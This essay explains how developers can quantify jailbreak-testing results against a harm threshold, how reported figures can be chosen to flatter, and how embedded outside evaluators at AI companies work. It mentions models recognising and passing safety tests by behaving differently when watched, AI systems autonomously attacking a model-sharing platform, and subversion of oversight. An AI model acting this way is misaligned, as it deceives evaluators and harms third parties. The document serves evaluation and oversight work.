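Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could relate test results to a threshold for severe harm. Their imaginary company has a model that could help a novice cause a disaster. The company trains the model to refuse, filters inputs and outputs, checks customers' identities, closes suspicious accounts, pays people who report jailbreaks and updates its protections every day. It wants to show that the expected harm the model adds is below a threshold, T, which could be a number of deaths per year.

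The company first measures the effort needed to evade its safeguards. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need help with. Skilled testers try to get answers, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's). This produces a curve for each tester of requests answered against time spent evading the safeguards. Constant bans would waste the testers' time, so the company lets them keep their accounts, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds hours to their recorded time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which determines how many hours to add.

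The company then has to estimate how many people would put in that much effort. Let *a* be the number of serious attempts per year, *D* the damage if one succeeds, *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* the distribution of the time that people invest. The expected damage per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The safeguards enter this formula as added time. If a novice needs a certain amount of time to work through *r* requests with an unguarded model, the same progress with the guarded model takes that time plus *E(r)*, the time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. The company calculates the damage with the guarded model, subtracts the damage people would do without any model, and compares the difference with T.

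Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose ten people a year make a serious attempt, and anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of causing a disaster:

| | Days of work needed | Share of people who would work that long | Expected disasters per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Unguarded model | 20 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Guarded model | 50 | 10% | 0.10 |

The unguarded model adds 0.38 disasters per year and the guarded one adds 0.08. If T is 0.1, the safeguards are good enough, even though an attacker who persists for 50 days can get every answer.

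A universal jailbreak doesn't immediately refute this safety case either. If somebody posted one online, the time a novice needs would fall from 50 days back to about 20, so the danger would still grow gradually. Clymer and colleagues ran a simulation with example numbers, in which the risk took three months to pass T after a jailbreak had made the safeguards useless. The company in their example promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within one month of seeing the risk rise toward T, which leaves a comfortable margin. The safety case fails if the company breaks that promise, or if the harm takes only a few days or a few requests. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem.

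### Where the inputs are weak

The numbers about people are mostly guesses. In the table above, if 20% of attackers, rather than 10%, would work for 50 days, the guarded model adds 0.18 disasters per year and fails. Probably no expert could tell those two cases apart. Clymer and colleagues admit that theirs is "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and only expert judgment supports several parts of their safety case. A company can choose cautious values, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution leads to false alarms and needless burdens on developers.

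The effort curves are better supported because they come from tests, but they depend on the testers being more skilled than the novices. A novice who can copy the best tester's method needs much less time than the average tester took. Clymer and colleagues partly address this by letting testers look for jailbreaks online and on black markets, and by continuing the tests after release. They also assume that a published jailbreak wouldn't lead more people to try, which seems optimistic. Doubling the number of attempts would double the expected damage.

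One assumption in the safety case, that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, has probably become weaker since 2025. Clymer and colleagues defended it partly by arguing that models didn't seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety tests, but models have since become much better at recognizing tests. They also argued that a model with bad goals of its own would be unlikely to try to help novices cause this kind of disaster, which still looks reasonable.

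Despite these weaknesses, the calculation is more useful than a success rate alone, because a critic who thinks that 10% should be 20% can change the number and see whether the conclusion still holds.

### Choosing flattering numbers

This much detail could also make the distortion worse by giving developers more choices. If a claim has six parts and each part has three defensible values, a developer can choose from 729 versions. The bookshop's owner, for example, could assume one account per attacker and report 17% instead of 84%.

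A claim about a defense depends on assumptions even when they are unstated. Anyone who advertises "99% blocked" has assumed one attempt per attacker without saying so. If the defense's owner openly assumes that an attacker has one account, a critic can reply that accounts are free and redo the calculation. The objection that owners choose their own assumptions is more serious when critics can't see the evidence behind a number.

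A recent example concerns the speed of AI research. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that a figure above two was plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had access to the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording may well have been accurate, but it drew attention to which side of two the estimate fell on. A developer could do the same with a defense by reporting a success rate of 9.9% as "under 10%".

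A developer can give up most of this freedom by publishing the whole claim before the test. If the developer announces a limit of 10% for attackers with ten accounts before hiring a tester, a result of 84% is a failure, and everyone will notice if the developer later switches to one account.

OpenAI has published four claims that Apollo Research will assess: training didn't encourage subversion, strong tests don't elicit it, models haven't attempted it in internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Because OpenAI published them before the assessment, it can't easily replace them with more convenient ones. But as worded, they leave out most of the six parts. "Strong" tests could mean a hundred attempts or a million. If the tests elicit subversion once in a million attempts, the second claim is literally false, though OpenAI might reasonably think it had done well. The fourth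 claim doesn't include a detection probability, and none of the four sets a limit on how much undetected subversion is acceptable.

### Testers from outside

Having someone other than the developer set the standard also helps. Before FAR.AI's ranking, according to its announcement, developers described safeguards in their own terms and usually compared a model with its predecessor. FAR.AI used the same attacks and standard for all four models, so no developer could pick a favorable comparison. But developers can prepare for a test once it is public. FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks and plans to keep raising the standard.

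Outsiders who see only the finished model miss a lot. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on how the company operates, including whether it monitors every use of a model. In September Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access.

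Anthropic's version came first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work and would publish its results. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require narrow redactions. In the first big test, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, noted no important redactions beyond those it pointed out in the text.

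METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where information is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgment because they can't redo the reasoning.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four groups in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months and can publicly explain the limits of its work. OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. If an employee tells the team something important, it can publish that information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, the team can say so.

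Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that it is taking no payment, that OpenAI must approve its staff, and that its access is not "employee-like". It may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results about such models. The unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Apollo is right that serious problems can appear long before release, Transluce won't be able to tell the public about the stage that may matter most.

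Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought this fell far short of what Sam Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had not met the promise, but was glad that it was letting credible groups in without being forced to.

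More access doesn't by itself make a tester independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't one, because it has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR itself discloses the social ties. Anthropic and OpenAI can end their arrangements with outside evaluators, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners. The evaluators are therefore a weaker check on a company that wants to get rid of them, though they can still catch mistakes and flattering wording at a company that lets them stay.

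Evaluators with inside access still need a well-specified test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Another team could build a toolkit like FAR.AI's and check whether a few hundred dollars is really enough to break Grok, but it would need Anthropic's permission to check METR's reading of the company's private figures.
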